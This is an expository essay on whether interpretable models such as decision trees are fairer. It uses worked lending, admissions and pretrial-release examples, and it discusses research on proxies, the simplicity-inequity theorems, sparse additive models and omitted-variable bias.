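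The claim holds here. The finished tree has only one split, which doesn't use gender, so it treats otherwise identical men and women alike. It is also calibrated, since flagged men and flagged women both have a 60% risk of default. But its impact is very unequal. It flags 35 of the 50 men (70%) and 15 of the 50 women (30%). Its false positive rates are very unequal too. Among people who would have repaid, it flags 14 of 26 men (54%) and 6 of 34 women (18%).

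Deleting the gender column before training would have produced the same tree and the same gaps. When a tree leaves out gender because gender is redundant, the omission changes nobody's result. Leaving gender out may still reassure applicants, and it avoids unequal treatment by the bank. Whether the remaining gap is unfair depends on why more men pay late, which the bank would have to find out some other way.

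### Splits that arise by chance

In this table, men and women default at exactly the same rate, which almost never happens in real data. The gain depends on the squared difference between the two rates, so it can't be negative, and it is zero only if the rates are equal. Nearly every variable therefore improves the fit to the training data a little, even a column of coin tosses.

Splitting on a variable that has nothing to do with the label still reduces impurity by luck, on average by the node's impurity divided by n − 1, where n is the number of cases in the node. This average gain is about 0.01 among the 50 late payers. In a node of five borrowers, two of whom defaulted, it is 0.12, which is more than the gain from splitting on late payment at the top of the tree. Because nodes get smaller further down a tree, splits there are more likely to reflect luck. Marshall (2001), in *The use of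 classification and regression trees in clinical epidemiology*, recalls a critic's warning from 1972 that a forerunner of CART might "make sense out of noise".

Pruning removes most of these splits, but not all. Suppose that chance alone decides which 30 of the 50 late payers default. About 17% of the time, seven or fewer of the 15 late-paying women will default. Because that is fewer than half, a split on gender would change their prediction to "will repay" and lower the training error by at least one percentage point. If the penalty per leaf is low enough, the tree keeps this split. Testing on held-out data makes this less likely, though with 100 borrowers the test is noisy too. With 10,000 borrowers, a chance difference this large would practically never occur near the top of the tree, but it could still occur in small nodes further down.

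Decision trees drop irrelevant variables, and let people see any that remain, only if someone keeps the trees small, for example by pruning. Jo, Aghaei and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Fair Decision Trees*, grew CART trees with the standard settings of a popular software library, except that each leaf had to contain at least three cases. The trees averaged 779 nodes for the COMPAS data, 5,101 for Adult (American census records from 1994, used to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000) and 329 for German Credit (1,000 loan applicants). A 329-node tree has 165 leaves, and the German Credit trees were trained on 750 people, so a typical leaf holds four or five applicants. Splits based on so few people mostly reflect chance, and nobody is likely to check all 164 splits for gender.

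### The advantage of variables with many values

CART uses the best split it can find, so a variable that allows many splits is more likely to produce a good one by chance. A gender column with two categories allows one split, while a postcode column with ten areas allows 511, the number of ways to divide ten areas into two groups.

Suppose the 50 late payers live in ten areas, five in each, and all have the same 60% risk of default. The number of defaults per area will still vary by chance. Typically, one area would have one default, two would have two, four would have three, two would have four and one would have five. CART can put the three worst areas on one side of a split, where 13 of 15 people defaulted, and the other seven on the other side, where 17 of 35 did. The gain is 0.061, about six times the average gain from gender by chance, although neither variable is related to default.

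Statisticians have known about this bias since the 1980s. It matters for fairness because a tree that has fitted noise is more likely to contain postcode than gender or race. Such a tree looks neutral, but its mistakes fall on particular neighbourhoods and, in a segregated city, on particular racial groups.

Later methods correct the bias by choosing the variable before looking for the split. Wei-Yin Loh and Yu-Shan Shih published QUEST in 1997, and Torsten Hothorn, Kurt Hornik and Achim Zeileis published conditional inference trees in 2006. Both methods test statistically whether each variable is associated with the label, adjusting for how many values the variable has, and then search for a split only on the variable with the strongest evidence of association. Conditional inference trees also stop splitting a node when no variable has a statistically significant association. At the usual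 5% threshold, this means that no more than about one in twenty nodes is split when no variable is associated with the label.

The original claim holds for these methods as long as "irrelevant" means unrelated to the recorded label. They don't help with a protected attribute that predicts the label, whether because of a real difference or because of biased records. As the data grow, splits that look useful only by chance become rarer, but a consistent difference between men and women becomes easier to detect, so CART, QUEST and conditional inference trees will all tend to split on sex.

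### Replacing one borrower

Trees are also unstable. Marshall notes that trees grown on different subsamples of the same data can differ in shape, which leaves the analyst with no obvious way to choose among them.

Replacing one of the 100 borrowers can change which variable CART splits on. Suppose the late-payment table also shows whether each borrower has been overdrawn, and half of the men and half of the women have been. Of the 50 overdrawn borrowers, 29 default, and of the other 50, 11 do. The gain from this column is 0.065, so CART still splits on late payment, which has a gain of 0.080. If a defaulter who had paid late but was never overdrawn is replaced with a defaulter who was overdrawn but had always paid on time, the gain from late payment falls to 0.071 and the gain from overdrafts rises to 0.074, so CART splits on overdrafts instead.

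With the new data, a tree based on either question is right about 69 of the 100 borrowers. But the late-payment tree flags about 70% of men and 30% of women, while the overdraft tree flags about half of each. So one borrower in a hundred determined whether the bank's model has a large gender gap. A tree that looks fair may be fair only by accident, and could stop being fair when the bank retrains it next year. However, an analyst who knows that several trees are equally accurate can look for the one with the smallest gap, which CART doesn't do.

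### Misreading a small tree

Even a tree short enough to read can mislead about which variables matter. Marshall examines a published tree for finding people at high risk of undiagnosed diabetes. One of its paths classifies people as high risk if they are over 45, not obese and have high blood pressure. Other paths already classify every obese person over 45 as high risk, so weight makes no difference for someone over 45 with high blood pressure. The "not obese" condition is there only because the tree had to split on obesity earlier, but a reader might take it to mean that high blood pressure is dangerous only in thinner people. In a larger tree for predicting tooth decay in children, four of the 11 conditions are redundant in this way, including one from which five of the end points branch.

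A lending tree could likewise split on gender and then apply the same tests to men and women with the same results, so gender would appear in the tree without affecting any decision. Leaving out a relevant variable is a more serious error. If gender matters only in combination with another variable, as in the constructed case from John and colleagues, CART may leave out both, so the absence of gender from a tree does not prove that gender is irrelevant.

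Leaf counts are also a poor measure of how simple a rule is. Marshall's example is a rule for low birth weight that flags mothers who are under 18 and Black, or who smoke and drink. The rule fits on one line, but the smallest ordinary tree for it has seven leaves. A rule with three such clauses of three conditions each apparently needs about 80. Because CART penalises each leaf, it can reject a rule that people would easily understand in favour of one that just fits the tree format better.

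### Lasso, boosting and random forests

Other methods besides trees also leave out redundant variables. The lasso, for example, is a form of regression that penalizes the total size of the coefficients, which pushes weak ones to exactly zero. On the late-payment data, it gives gender a coefficient of zero whatever the size of the penalty. With a mild penalty, it flags the same 50 borrowers as the tree, so the gap between men and women is also the same.

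Boosting can also leave gender out, although, unlike the lasso, it usually doesn't produce a readable model. Suppose each round of boosting adds a tree with a single split, chosen to reduce the remaining squared errors. In the late-payment data, late payment explains more of those errors than gender does in every round, so gender never enters the model, even after hundreds of rounds. In real data, boosting eventually starts to fit noise, so the analyst has to stop it in time, much as they would have to prune a tree.

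Unlike a single decision tree, a random forest considers only a random selection of the variables at each split, so gender is available at some nodes where late payment isn't. Gender, and even a column of coin tosses, will therefore appear in many of the trees. The damage is usually limited, because the effects of splits that helped only by chance tend to cancel out when the trees' predictions are averaged.

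Comparing the variables in two models can thus be a poor way to judge which one treats groups more equally. On the Adult data, Raff and colleagues measured the difference between the average prediction for men and for women. It was 0.36 for a single CART tree and 0.30 for a random forest, which was also slightly more accurate (85.0% compared with 83.6%). The forests also had smaller gaps on German Credit and a set of hospital records, but they gave nearly everyone in those datasets the same prediction, so these results are weak evidence that forests treat groups more equally.

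Selection combined with a penalty or a stopping rule therefore removes useless variables. Many readable models and some black boxes have these features. The advantage of a small tree is that people can check which variables are left.

### Trees with fairness built in

Some of CART's faults come from choosing one split at a time. Optimal tree methods instead search for the best whole tree of a given size, so they can find combinations of variables that CART would miss. *Talking Trees* (Yakushev, Shutova and colleagues, 2025) notes that such exact methods scale poorly to large datasets and deep trees. An optimal tree is also no more likely than a CART tree to leave out gender when gender predicts the label, and may even be more likely to use it.

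The analyst has to add fairness as a separate requirement. Jo and colleagues search for the most accurate tree of up to three levels that keeps the gap between groups within a limit δ, which the analyst sets. The gap can be in how often the tree predicts the outcome for each group, or in the false positive or true positive rates. Their experiments vary δ but not the list of variables.

On the COMPAS data, this method produced trees with accuracies from 55% to 68% and racial disparities from zero to 25 percentage points. The least accurate of these trees did no better than predicting "no arrest" for everyone. On Adult, the trees differed by at most 5 points in accuracy and 10 points in disparity. At disparity levels that both could reach, the best complex model was on average 4.2 points more accurate than the optimal tree. But the optimal trees regularly reached disparities near zero, while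 the complex models rarely did, even with methods designed to make them fairer. The search was so slow that many of the three-level trees were unfinished after three hours, and Jo and colleagues could train on only 2,700 people from Adult.

A simpler approach changes only CART's gain formula. Raff and colleagues take each split's gain for predicting the label and subtract its gain for predicting the protected attribute. In the late-payment example, 70% of late payers are men, compared with 30% of the others, so late payment separates men from women exactly as well as it separates defaulters from the rest. Its score is 0.08 − 0.08 = 0, and the score for gender is far below zero. An algorithm that requires a positive score would make no split and would predict that everyone repays, which closes the gap but raises the number of errors from 30 to 40.

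Something similar seems to have happened in the experiments. On German Credit, the fair random forest had no disparity, gave every applicant the same prediction as their nearest neighbours, and was right 70.0% of the time. In that dataset 70% of applicants are good credit risks, so the forest was almost certainly calling everyone a good risk. On Adult, the fair version of a single tree cut the gap from 0.36 to 0.007, but accuracy fell from 83.6% to 75.1%, about what you get by predicting a low income for everybody. A lender could not use such models because they don't distinguish between applicants.

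Peng, Zhuo and colleagues (2025), in *Software Engineering Principles for Fairer Systems*, trace the idea of weighing both gains to work by Faisal Kamiran and others in 2010. Their method, GroupCART, grows up to 20 trees, each with a different balance between predicting the label and ignoring the protected attribute. It keeps the trees with the best trade-offs and combines their votes. Over nine tests, tuning the balance reduced the average distance to a perfect score on accuracy and fairness combined from 0.85 to 0.73, although it made no difference for race on the COMPAS data. A person can't follow a model made of up to 20 voting trees, so GroupCART loses some of the readability that is a reason for using trees.

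Peng and colleagues also use a test called the flip rate. The analyst reverses everyone's protected attribute, runs the model again and counts how many predictions change. With 20 trees, the flip rate fell to zero. The test is a good check for unequal treatment, including in black boxes, but it can miss unequal outcomes. The simple late-payment tree also has a flip rate of zero, yet it flags more than twice as many men as women.

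The newest variation is to request fairness in plain words. Yakushev and colleagues gave a language model, GPT-5, tools for growing, testing and editing trees. Its trees did better than carefully tuned CART trees on 16 of 17 small datasets. When it was instructed to reduce gender bias on the Adult data, the gaps between men and women shrank considerably. The tree still ranked people better than CART did, though less well than without that instruction. Yakushev and colleagues call this a coarse first exploration, but it addresses a weakness of the gain formula, which ignores what a column means. A language model may recognise that "husband" reveals someone's sex.

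### Swiss jobseekers with and without the protected attributes

*Fairness-Aware and Interpretable Policy Learning* (Bearth, Lechner and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct test of what happens when protected attributes are removed from a small decision tree. It uses Swiss records of people who were unemployed in 2003 to design rules for assigning them to programmes such as vocational training and computer courses. A black-box model estimated how many months each person would work in the 31 months after starting each programme. One rule assigned each person to the programme with their highest estimate. The other rules were trees of up to three levels based on age, past earnings and whether the person had a degree, with or without gender and nationality. An exact search chose each tree to maximise average employment.

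The table shows estimated results for 11,860 people whose records were not used to build the rules. Disparity is Cramér's V, which is 0 if programme assignments have no association with gender and nationality and 1 if the association is perfect. The last two columns give the disparity after Bearth and colleagues rebuilt the rules to maximise employment in a later period only.

| Rule | Months employed | Disparity | Disparity, months 13–24 | Disparity, months 20–31 |
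|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black box | 18.17 | 0.097 | 0.076 | 0.096 |
| Tree with gender and nationality | 17.91 | 0.459 | 0.263 | 0.252 |
| Tree without them | 17.88 | 0.266 | 0.379 | 0.354 |
| Tree adjusted for fairness | 17.88 | 0.077 | 0.016 | 0.029 |
| Computer course for everyone | 17.87 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The tree used the protected attributes when they were available, since otherwise the search would have returned the same tree with and without them. Removing them reduced the disparity by about two fifths when the goal was employment over the whole period, but increased it for both of the later periods. Bearth and colleagues attribute the increase to proxies. A three-level tree has room for only a few questions, so without gender and nationality it relies more on earnings, age and degrees, which differ a good deal between the groups.

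The comparison with the black box is stronger evidence against the claim that readable models are fairer. The black box had access to gender and nationality and the tree did not, yet the tree's assignments depended on them much more. One likely reason is that the tree sorts people by a few sharp thresholds, so everyone below a certain income gets the same course, while the black box uses dozens of characteristics that partly offset one another. The study covers only one country and one kind of decision, and a different course isn't necessarily a worse one.

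The splits that caused this disparity also barely increased employment. Sending everyone to a computer course would give 17.87 months of employment on average, and the tree without gender and nationality adds only 0.01 months, or a few hours. The search had no penalty for extra splits, so any improvement was enough to justify one. With a penalty for each leaf, as in CART, the tree might well have ended up with no splits and therefore no disparity.

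The adjusted tree makes assignments nearly equal while barely reducing employment. To build it, Bearth and colleagues replaced each person's age, earnings and degree status with their rank within their own group, so a Swiss man whose earnings are in the middle for Swiss men counts the same as a foreign woman whose earnings are in the middle for foreign women. They then converted the ranks back into francs and years to make the tree readable. Where many people share the same value, a random draw decides which branch some of them take. Compared with the tree that lacked gender and nationality, about 5% of people could expect to work less and another 5% to work more. The 185 people who lost most could expect to work about two months less each.

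Because the thresholds differ by group, the printed version of this tree has to start with the person's gender and nationality. It is the fairest of the three trees by the measure in the table, and it also most openly applies different rules to men and women, and to Swiss and foreign jobseekers.

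## The argument that simplifying a model increases inequality

In the Swiss study, a three-level tree that used neither gender nor nationality still produced assignments more closely tied to both than a black box did. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2018), in *Simplicity Creates Inequity*, give a general reason to expect such results. Many simple rules work by treating different people alike. They prove that, under certain conditions, there is always a more complex rule that is both more accurate and better for a disadvantaged group. They also prove that simplifying gives a decision-maker a reason to count membership in that group against people. If they are right, a lender who chooses a short tree may be giving up both accuracy and fairness.

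### A college that stops reading essays

Kleinberg and Mullainathan use the example of a college that drops the admissions essay to simplify its ranking. They give no figures, but the following ones fit their model. Suppose 100 applicants have strong grades. Sixty went to well-funded schools (the advantaged group) and 40 to poorly funded ones (the disadvantaged group). An applicant's value to the college, such as their chance of graduating, depends on their grades and essay but not on which school they attended.

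| | Advantaged | Disadvantaged | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong essay | 40 | 10 | 0.9 |
| Weak essay | 20 | 30 | 0.5 |

Without the essays, the college cannot tell these applicants apart, so it gives all 100 their average value, 0.7. The ten disadvantaged applicants with strong essays lose their only way to stand out.

The school an applicant attended is also informative now, though knowing it added nothing while the college read essays. The advantaged applicants average 0.77 and the disadvantaged ones 0.60, so a college that cares only about graduation does better by preferring the advantaged group. The table compares four ways to fill 50 places.

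| How the college fills 50 places | Average value | Disadvantaged share |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery among all 100 | 0.70 | 40% |
| Lottery among the 60 advantaged applicants | 0.77 | 0% |
| Everyone with a strong essay | 0.90 | 20% |
| The ten disadvantaged applicants with strong essays, then a lottery among the rest | 0.72 | 47% |

The last rule beats the simple lottery on both measures, but reading everyone's essay does not, because it halves the disadvantaged share. Kleinberg and Mullainathan give a similar example in which ranking everyone by true value admits fewer disadvantaged people than a one-variable rule at some admission rates. They therefore claim only that some rule improves on the simple one on both measures, not that the most accurate model is the fairest.

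### The conditions and the two theorems

In the general model, each applicant has a list of features x and belongs to group A (advantaged) or group D (disadvantaged). The true value f(x) is the same for both groups once the features are known. The groups differ in how common each set of features is. If f(x) > f(x′), then

μ(x, A)/μ(x, D) > μ(x′, A)/μ(x′, D)

where μ is the share of the population with those features in that group. In words, the ratio of advantaged to disadvantaged people rises with every step up in value. In the college it is 40 to 10 among strong essays and 20 to 30 among weak ones. Both groups must also include some people with every combination of features, and a technical condition rules out coincidental ties between averages.

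A simplification groups applicants into cells and gives everyone in a cell the same score, the average of their true values. It is simple if each cell fixes some features and allows any value for the rest, as in "strong grades, any essay, any school". The leaves of a decision tree are cells of this kind, as are the groups left when an analyst deletes a column. A simplification is non-trivial if at least one cell contains applicants with different true values.

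The college admits people from the highest-scoring cell downwards and holds a lottery for the remaining places in the last cell it reaches. Kleinberg and Mullainathan judge the result by efficiency, the average value of those admitted, and equity, the share of those admitted who come from group D. One rule strictly improves on another if it does at least as well on both measures for every number of places, and better on both for some number.

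They prove that every non-trivial simple rule can be strictly improved in this sense. Most of the proof works like the last line of the table. If a cell contains both groups, they move some of its most valuable D applicants into a cell of their own. These applicants are worth more than the old cell's average, so they rise in the ranking, which raises both efficiency and equity. The harder case is a rule that already separates the groups wherever it lumps people together. Here the condition on ratios guarantees that some A applicant scores higher than a D applicant with identical features. Moving one or both towards their shared true value then improves both measures.

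Sometimes the only way to improve on the simple rule is to pick a random fraction of the people who share a set of features and move them in the ranking. A lottery then decides which of two applicants with the same features ranks higher.

The other theorem concerns non-trivial rules that ignore group membership. Splitting every cell of such a rule by group raises efficiency and lowers equity. Within any mixed cell, the more valuable applicants are more often from group A, so the A applicants have a higher average value than the D applicants, and the split ranks them ahead. A decision-maker who knew every applicant's true value would gain nothing from knowing their group, so it is simplification that creates the incentive to use group membership.

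Something like this seems to happen in hiring. Kleinberg and Mullainathan cite a field experiment by Agan and Starr on "ban-the-box" laws, which stop employers from asking job applicants about criminal records. Racial gaps in callbacks grew after the laws took effect. One interpretation is that employers who could no longer see a record used race to guess whether an applicant had one. The theorem applies to human decisions as well as algorithmic ones.

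### A short model can prefer the irrelevant variable

Another of Kleinberg and Mullainathan's examples concerns the hope that small models leave out irrelevant variables. Suppose an employer considers applicants qualified if they pass at least two of three tests. Half the applicants are advantaged and have a 90% chance of passing each test, while the rest have a 10% chance. Once the three results are known, group membership has no effect on whether an applicant is qualified.

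Suppose the employer wants a model with only one variable. Among people who passed a given test, 91.0% are qualified, compared with 97.2% of advantaged people. The best one-variable model therefore uses group membership, the only one of the four variables that doesn't affect qualification, and rejects every disadvantaged applicant. CART would also split on group membership first, because it separates qualified from unqualified people better than any single test.

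The effect requires a large gap between the groups. If advantaged applicants passed each test less than about 71% of the time and the others more than about 29%, a test result would be the better choice. Kleinberg and Mullainathan present the construction only as proof that the effect is possible, but it shows that keeping a model short can introduce a protected attribute, even one that a longer model would not need.

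### The improved rule uses group membership

The college's improved rule uses essays only when assessing disadvantaged applicants. In this example, no rule that is blind to group membership could raise both the average value of those admitted and the share who are disadvantaged. If s is the share of admitted applicants with strong essays, the average value under such a rule is 0.5 + 0.4s and the disadvantaged share is 0.6 − 0.4s, so raising one lowers the other by the same amount.

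If the groups are defined by race or gender, such a rule is unequal treatment, and the law may forbid it. Kleinberg and Mullainathan reply that many admissions offices already consider disadvantage by region or schooling, and that lawmakers should know the drawbacks of a ban on using group membership. Both points are fair, but the theorem offers no usable alternative to a bank that cannot lawfully use race.

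If the college may use group membership, it has better options. It could read every essay and reserve 24 of the 50 places for disadvantaged applicants, which would give an average value of 0.79 and a disadvantaged share of 48%. Most of the gain in value comes from reading the essays, and the gain in equity comes from reserving places.

All of this is possible with a readable model. The rule "Admit disadvantaged applicants with strong essays, then hold a lottery" fits on two lines, and anyone could follow it. It still doesn't count as simple in Kleinberg and Mullainathan's sense, because the applicants left for the lottery don't form a cell that fixes some features and leaves the rest open.

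### True values that nobody has

The theorem guarantees that a better rule exists, but it doesn't guarantee that a training algorithm will find it. The proof builds the rule from the true value of every combination of features, which real organisations have to estimate from past cases. With 20 yes/no features there are more than a million combinations, so most would contain few past cases or none, and splitting off a group with so few cases may just fit noise.

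In experiments by Jo and colleagues, complex models were more accurate than small trees at equal disparity. But the complex models rarely got close to zero disparity, partly because the methods available for them adjusted disparity only indirectly.

Giving a model more variables doesn't reliably make it fairer either. *SoK* (Ferry, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2023), a survey of research on fairness, interpretability and privacy, describes an experiment that varied the number of features available to a classifier. The effect on fairness depended on how the protected attribute, the other features and the label were correlated. When the protected attribute was even moderately correlated with the label, using it greatly increased unfairness.

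This objection is weaker when an organisation already has useful information and discards it to keep a model short. For example, a college that has graded essays cannot claim that it doesn't know who wrote the good ones.

### Lumping people together and other ways to be readable

The theorems are about lumping people together, which black boxes also do. A neural network trained without the essay column cannot distinguish the 100 applicants any better than a tree can. Kleinberg and Mullainathan list the cost of collecting data as a source of simplification, along with rules such as CART's minimum node size. A more general version of their first theorem applies to any rule that ignores group membership, mixes people of different value in the same cell and scores each cell by its average, even if the cells are hard to describe.

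Some readable models, such as a weighted sum of 15 variables, can give almost every applicant a different score, so they hardly lump applicants together. Kleinberg and Mullainathan leave open whether their results extend to linear models, whose scores need not equal the average true value of the people who receive them. The same question is open for additive models. The argument is therefore strong against short decision trees and deleting variables, but it doesn't support a general preference for black boxes.

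### How much disadvantage, and what counts as equity

The condition on ratios is also demanding, because a higher average value for group A is not enough to satisfy it. Kleinberg and Mullainathan construct a population in which A averages 0.182 and D averages 0.174, but D has the higher average both among people with a certain feature (0.825 against 0.72) and among people without it (0.050 against 0.047). This kind of reversal within subgroups is known as Simpson's paradox. If a model for this population uses only that feature, adding group membership helps group D and makes the model more accurate, which is the opposite of what the theorem predicts. An analyst would have to check which pattern the data follow.

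This model measures equity by counting the disadvantaged applicants admitted, so admitting an unqualified one raises equity as much as admitting a qualified one. Agarwal's *Trade-Offs between Fairness and Interpretability in Machine Learning* instead uses a weighted sum of errors. Rejecting good applicants from group D and accepting bad ones from group A count at least as heavily as accepting bad applicants from D and rejecting good ones from A, and a classifier that makes no errors is perfectly fair. With this measure, Agarwal proves a version of the first theorem for rules that ignore group membership, without the condition on ratios. This addresses the objection to counting admissions but not the one about group membership, because the proof again moves a few of the best disadvantaged applicants in a mixed cell up the ranking.

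In *Disciplining deliberation*, Fazelpour objects more broadly to arguments of this type, because a trade-off between two formal measures, such as accuracy and a fairness score, does not directly imply a conflict between the values behind them. That seems right here, since a college might publish its rule so that applicants can challenge mistakes, and neither efficiency nor equity as defined above would measure that benefit.

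The most serious assumption is that f is an unbiased measure of what the college cares about. If graders mark down good essays from poorly funded schools, f will contain the same error, and dropping the essay might help the disadvantaged group. The proofs hold for any f the analyst supplies, so they can't be used to check whether f is biased.

### Additive models that use few variables

The best evidence on real data comes from *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (Chang, Tan and colleagues, 2021), which compares two versions of the explainable boosting machine, a type of generalised additive model (GAM). The ordinary version adds small trees for each variable in turn, so all the variables contribute. The sparse version always adds the next tree for the variable that reduces the error most, so it relies on a few strong variables and gives the rest little weight.

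The table shows their results for selected groups in the COMPAS and Adult data, measured by cross-entropy loss. This loss is lower for better predictions and highest for confident mistakes.

| Group | People | Ordinary | Sparse | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, everyone | 6,172 | 0.586 | 0.589 | +0.5% |
| COMPAS, white | 2,103 | 0.590 | 0.590 | 0.0% |
| COMPAS, Black | 3,175 | 0.591 | 0.595 | +0.7% |
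| COMPAS, Asian | 31 | 0.470 | 0.500 | +6.5% |
| COMPAS, Native American | 11 | 0.571 | 0.558 | −2.3% |
| Adult, everyone | 32,561 | 0.265 | 0.279 | +5.3% |
| Adult, white | 27,816 | 0.277 | 0.291 | +5.2% |
| Adult, race "Other" | 271 | 0.137 | 0.164 | +19.1% |
| Adult, men | 21,790 | 0.321 | 0.336 | +4.8% |
| Adult, women | 10,771 | 0.152 | 0.163 | +7.4% |

Chang and colleagues conclude that sparse additive models can be unfair to rare groups. A variable that matters only for a small group barely changes the overall error, so a method that selects the variables that reduce this error most tends to leave it out.

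The mechanism is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than the percentages make it seem. The COMPAS data include only 31 Asian and 11 Native American defendants, and the loss for Native Americans fell. The groups in the Adult data are larger, but their percentage changes are calculated from different starting losses. Women's loss rose by 0.011 and men's by 0.015, so in absolute terms the sparse model's predictions worsened more for men. Loss for the racial group "Other" did rise more than for white people in absolute terms, by 0.027 compared with 0.014, but the sparse model still predicted incomes better for that group.

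Deleting a protected attribute had similar effects. Without the race column, the ordinary model's loss on the Adult data rose by 0.15% overall but by 5.6% for the 311 people recorded as American Indian or Eskimo. Without the sex column, the loss rose by 5.8% for women and 1.5% for men. In this case, the absolute rise was also larger for women (0.009 compared with 0.005).

A sparse model can also mislead its readers. On the COMPAS data, the sparse version showed little or no effect of race and sex, while the ordinary version showed clear effects of both. The two had nearly the same overall accuracy. Chang and colleagues warn that a sparse model can shift a racial pattern onto proxies for race, so a flat curve for race can falsely reassure people. They recommend the ordinary version for finding bias.

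Both versions are additive models that a person can plot and inspect, so this is evidence against using few variables, not against transparency. It is still a problem for people who want models to be short as well as fair, because the version that reveals more about race and sex has more curves to read.

### Who gets the readable rule

An organisation can also simplify a model for only some of the people it decides about. A hybrid model applies a few readable rules to the cases they cover and sends everyone else to a black box. *When Interpretability Is Unequally Distributed* (Jabbar Zare, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2026) gives an example trained on the COMPAS data. Its rules predict no new arrest for people aged 30 or over with three or fewer prior crimes, and a new arrest for people aged 24 to 30 with more than five prior crimes. A random forest makes the predictions for everyone else.

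They tested four methods for building such models on COMPAS, Adult and American employment records for 208,358 people. For each method, they trained 10,010 models on resampled data and kept those whose accuracy was close to the best. They then measured the share of each group that received a readable decision and took the difference between the highest and lowest shares.

The gaps were substantial in nearly every setting. In several cases they approached 100 percentage points, meaning one group almost always got the readable rules and another almost always got the black box. They were usually largest when the rules covered between a quarter and three quarters of people. On COMPAS, one method generally gave African-American defendants readable decisions less often than other defendants.

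Jabbar Zare and colleagues leave the causes for later work. Age probably explains part of the COMPAS result, because two of the three rules in the printed example apply only to people aged 30 or over, and Black defendants in these data are younger on average.

A readable decision isn't necessarily more favourable or more accurate, so these gaps differ from the inequity in Kleinberg and Mullainathan's theorems. Defendants sent to the random forest lose the chance to see which facts counted against them. If readable rules help people catch errors, some groups get less of that help under a hybrid model.

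The gap is fairly easy to reduce. Jabbar Zare and colleagues changed two of the methods to reject any set of rules whose coverage differed between groups by more than five percentage points in the training data. This greatly reduced the gaps on new data, with little change in accuracy and at most a few extra rules. It often also made the predictions more equal. For one method, among the COMPAS models with the most readable decisions, tightening the limit on the gender gap from 25 points to 5 cut the average difference in true positive rates from about 25 points to about 18.

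Even with the limit, models of nearly equal accuracy often differed in whether they used a readable rule or the random forest for the same person. Whether a defendant could read the reason for a decision therefore depended arbitrarily on which of these models the court adopted.

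## The argument that data and proxies matter more than the type of model

Some researchers think lenders, courts and hospitals should worry about their data rather than the type of model they use. In their view, a model's unfairness comes from its inputs and the label it is trained to predict, so a short tree and a neural network trained on the same table will produce unfair decisions for the same people. Rudin and her critics, by contrast, both assume that the type of model matters.

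### What any model learns from the same table

Training pushes a model towards the average label for each combination of inputs. Suppose 30% of past applicants with a certain income, age and postcode defaulted. With enough data, any model flexible enough to single these applicants out, whether a large decision tree or a neural network, will predict a risk of about 30% for the next one. If the default records are wrong, or if the postcode mainly reveals race, both models have the same problem.

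Deleting the race column doesn't help much if other columns contain the same information, a problem computer scientists call redundant encoding. Yang and Dobbie (2020), in *Equal Protection Under Algorithms*, quote the law professor Pauline Kim's warning that a person's school and address may correlate closely with race, and that Facebook likes can predict race and sex accurately.

Several columns together can reveal race even if each looks harmless. Suppose there are two groups of equal size and a set of yes/no variables, each true for 70% of group A and 30% of group B, and unrelated to one another within each group. Guessing someone's group from one variable is correct 70% of the time. Going by the majority of five variables is correct 84% of the time, and going by the majority of fifteen is correct 95% of the time.

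This arithmetic slightly favours short models, since a tree limited to three of these variables could correctly predict the group 78% of the time. But the Swiss tree without gender or nationality had a larger disparity than the black box, so the evidence doesn't support the claim that every model makes the same mistakes. It better supports the weaker claim that choosing a readable model doesn't remove a proxy or correct a bad label.

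### How a criminal record absorbs the effect of race

Removing a variable also changes the weights of the remaining variables, which economists call omitted-variable bias. Yang and Dobbie illustrate it with 100 imaginary defendants, some of whom will miss a court date if released. These counts reproduce their results.

| | Black | White |
|---|---|---|
| Prior record, misses court | 35 | 10 |
| Prior record, appears | 5 | 5 |
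| No record, misses court | 5 | 0 |
| No record, appears | 5 | 35 |
| Total | 50 | 50 |

Among people of all races, 45 of the 55 with a record miss court (82%), compared with 5 of the 45 without one (11%). A regression that leaves out race therefore adds 70.7 percentage points to the predicted risk of missing court for a person with a record. When race is included, the regression adds 54.1 points for a record and 33.0 for being Black.

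The extra 16.7 points in the first regression come from race. If β₁ is the weight of a record when race is included, β₂ is the weight of race, and α is how much more common Black defendants are among people with a record, then

weight of a record without race = β₁ + β₂α

Here 73% of people with a record are Black, compared with 22% of people without one, so α is 0.505 and the weight is 54.1 + 33.0 × 0.505, or about 70.7. Removing race does not change a proxy's weight if race adds no information once the other inputs are known, because β₂ is then zero. That is why deleting gender changed nothing in the late-payment example.

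A well-trained neural network or a decision tree that splits on prior record would also predict 82% and 11%, because there is nothing else to learn from one yes/no input.

Yang and Dobbie propose a remedy from earlier work by Pope and Sydnor. The analyst first estimates the weights with race included, so that the record gets only its own 54.1 points. The analyst then makes predictions using the average value of race for everyone. In the example, everyone with a record gets a predicted risk of 74% and everyone else gets 20%, whatever their race.

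The average scores of Black and white defendants differ by 60 points if the model uses race directly, 35 points if it leaves race out, and 27 points after the correction. The 27 points remain because 80% of the Black defendants have a record, compared with 30% of the white defendants. If the police are quicker to arrest Black people, the correction leaves that bias in place, and Yang and Dobbie know of no systematic way to remove it. The correction also makes the score less accurate, since people with a record now get a risk of 74% although 82% of them miss court.

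Their second remedy is to estimate the weights from white defendants only and apply them to everyone. They reason that discrimination is less likely to have distorted white people's records.

### Pretrial release in New York

Yang and Dobbie reviewed eight tools that American police, courts and parole boards use, including COMPAS and the PSA, and found that none uses race. Three also leave out some likely proxies for race. The US Parole Commission, for example, dropped employment and education from its score because they correlated strongly with race. But all eight use information about offences or criminal history, which also correlates with race.

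Yang and Dobbie used records of New York City criminal cases from November 2008 to November 2013 to predict missed court dates in 264,379 cases involving Black and white men released before trial. Their linear model resembled the PSA and used age, current charges, past convictions, past missed court dates and the average income of the county of arrest. Every input correlated with race. Black defendants had previously missed 1.9 court dates on average, compared with 0.9 for white defendants, and 4% of Black defendants faced a drink-driving charge, compared with 12% of white defendants.

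With race in the model, Black defendants were 3.5 points more likely to miss court than otherwise similar white defendants. Removing race changed the other weights slightly. Being ten years older lowered the predicted risk by 2.8 points instead of 2.6, and a drink-driving charge lowered it by 7.2 points instead of 6.4.

Yang and Dobbie then simulated releasing the half of defendants with the lowest scores. Black defendants made up 76% of the cases.

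| Model | Black share of those released | Share of those released who miss court |
|---|---|---|
| With race | 63.6% | 8.35% |
| Without race | 69.5% | 8.38% |
| Race averaged out | 70.4% | 8.40% |
| Weights from white defendants only | 70.3% | 8.42% |

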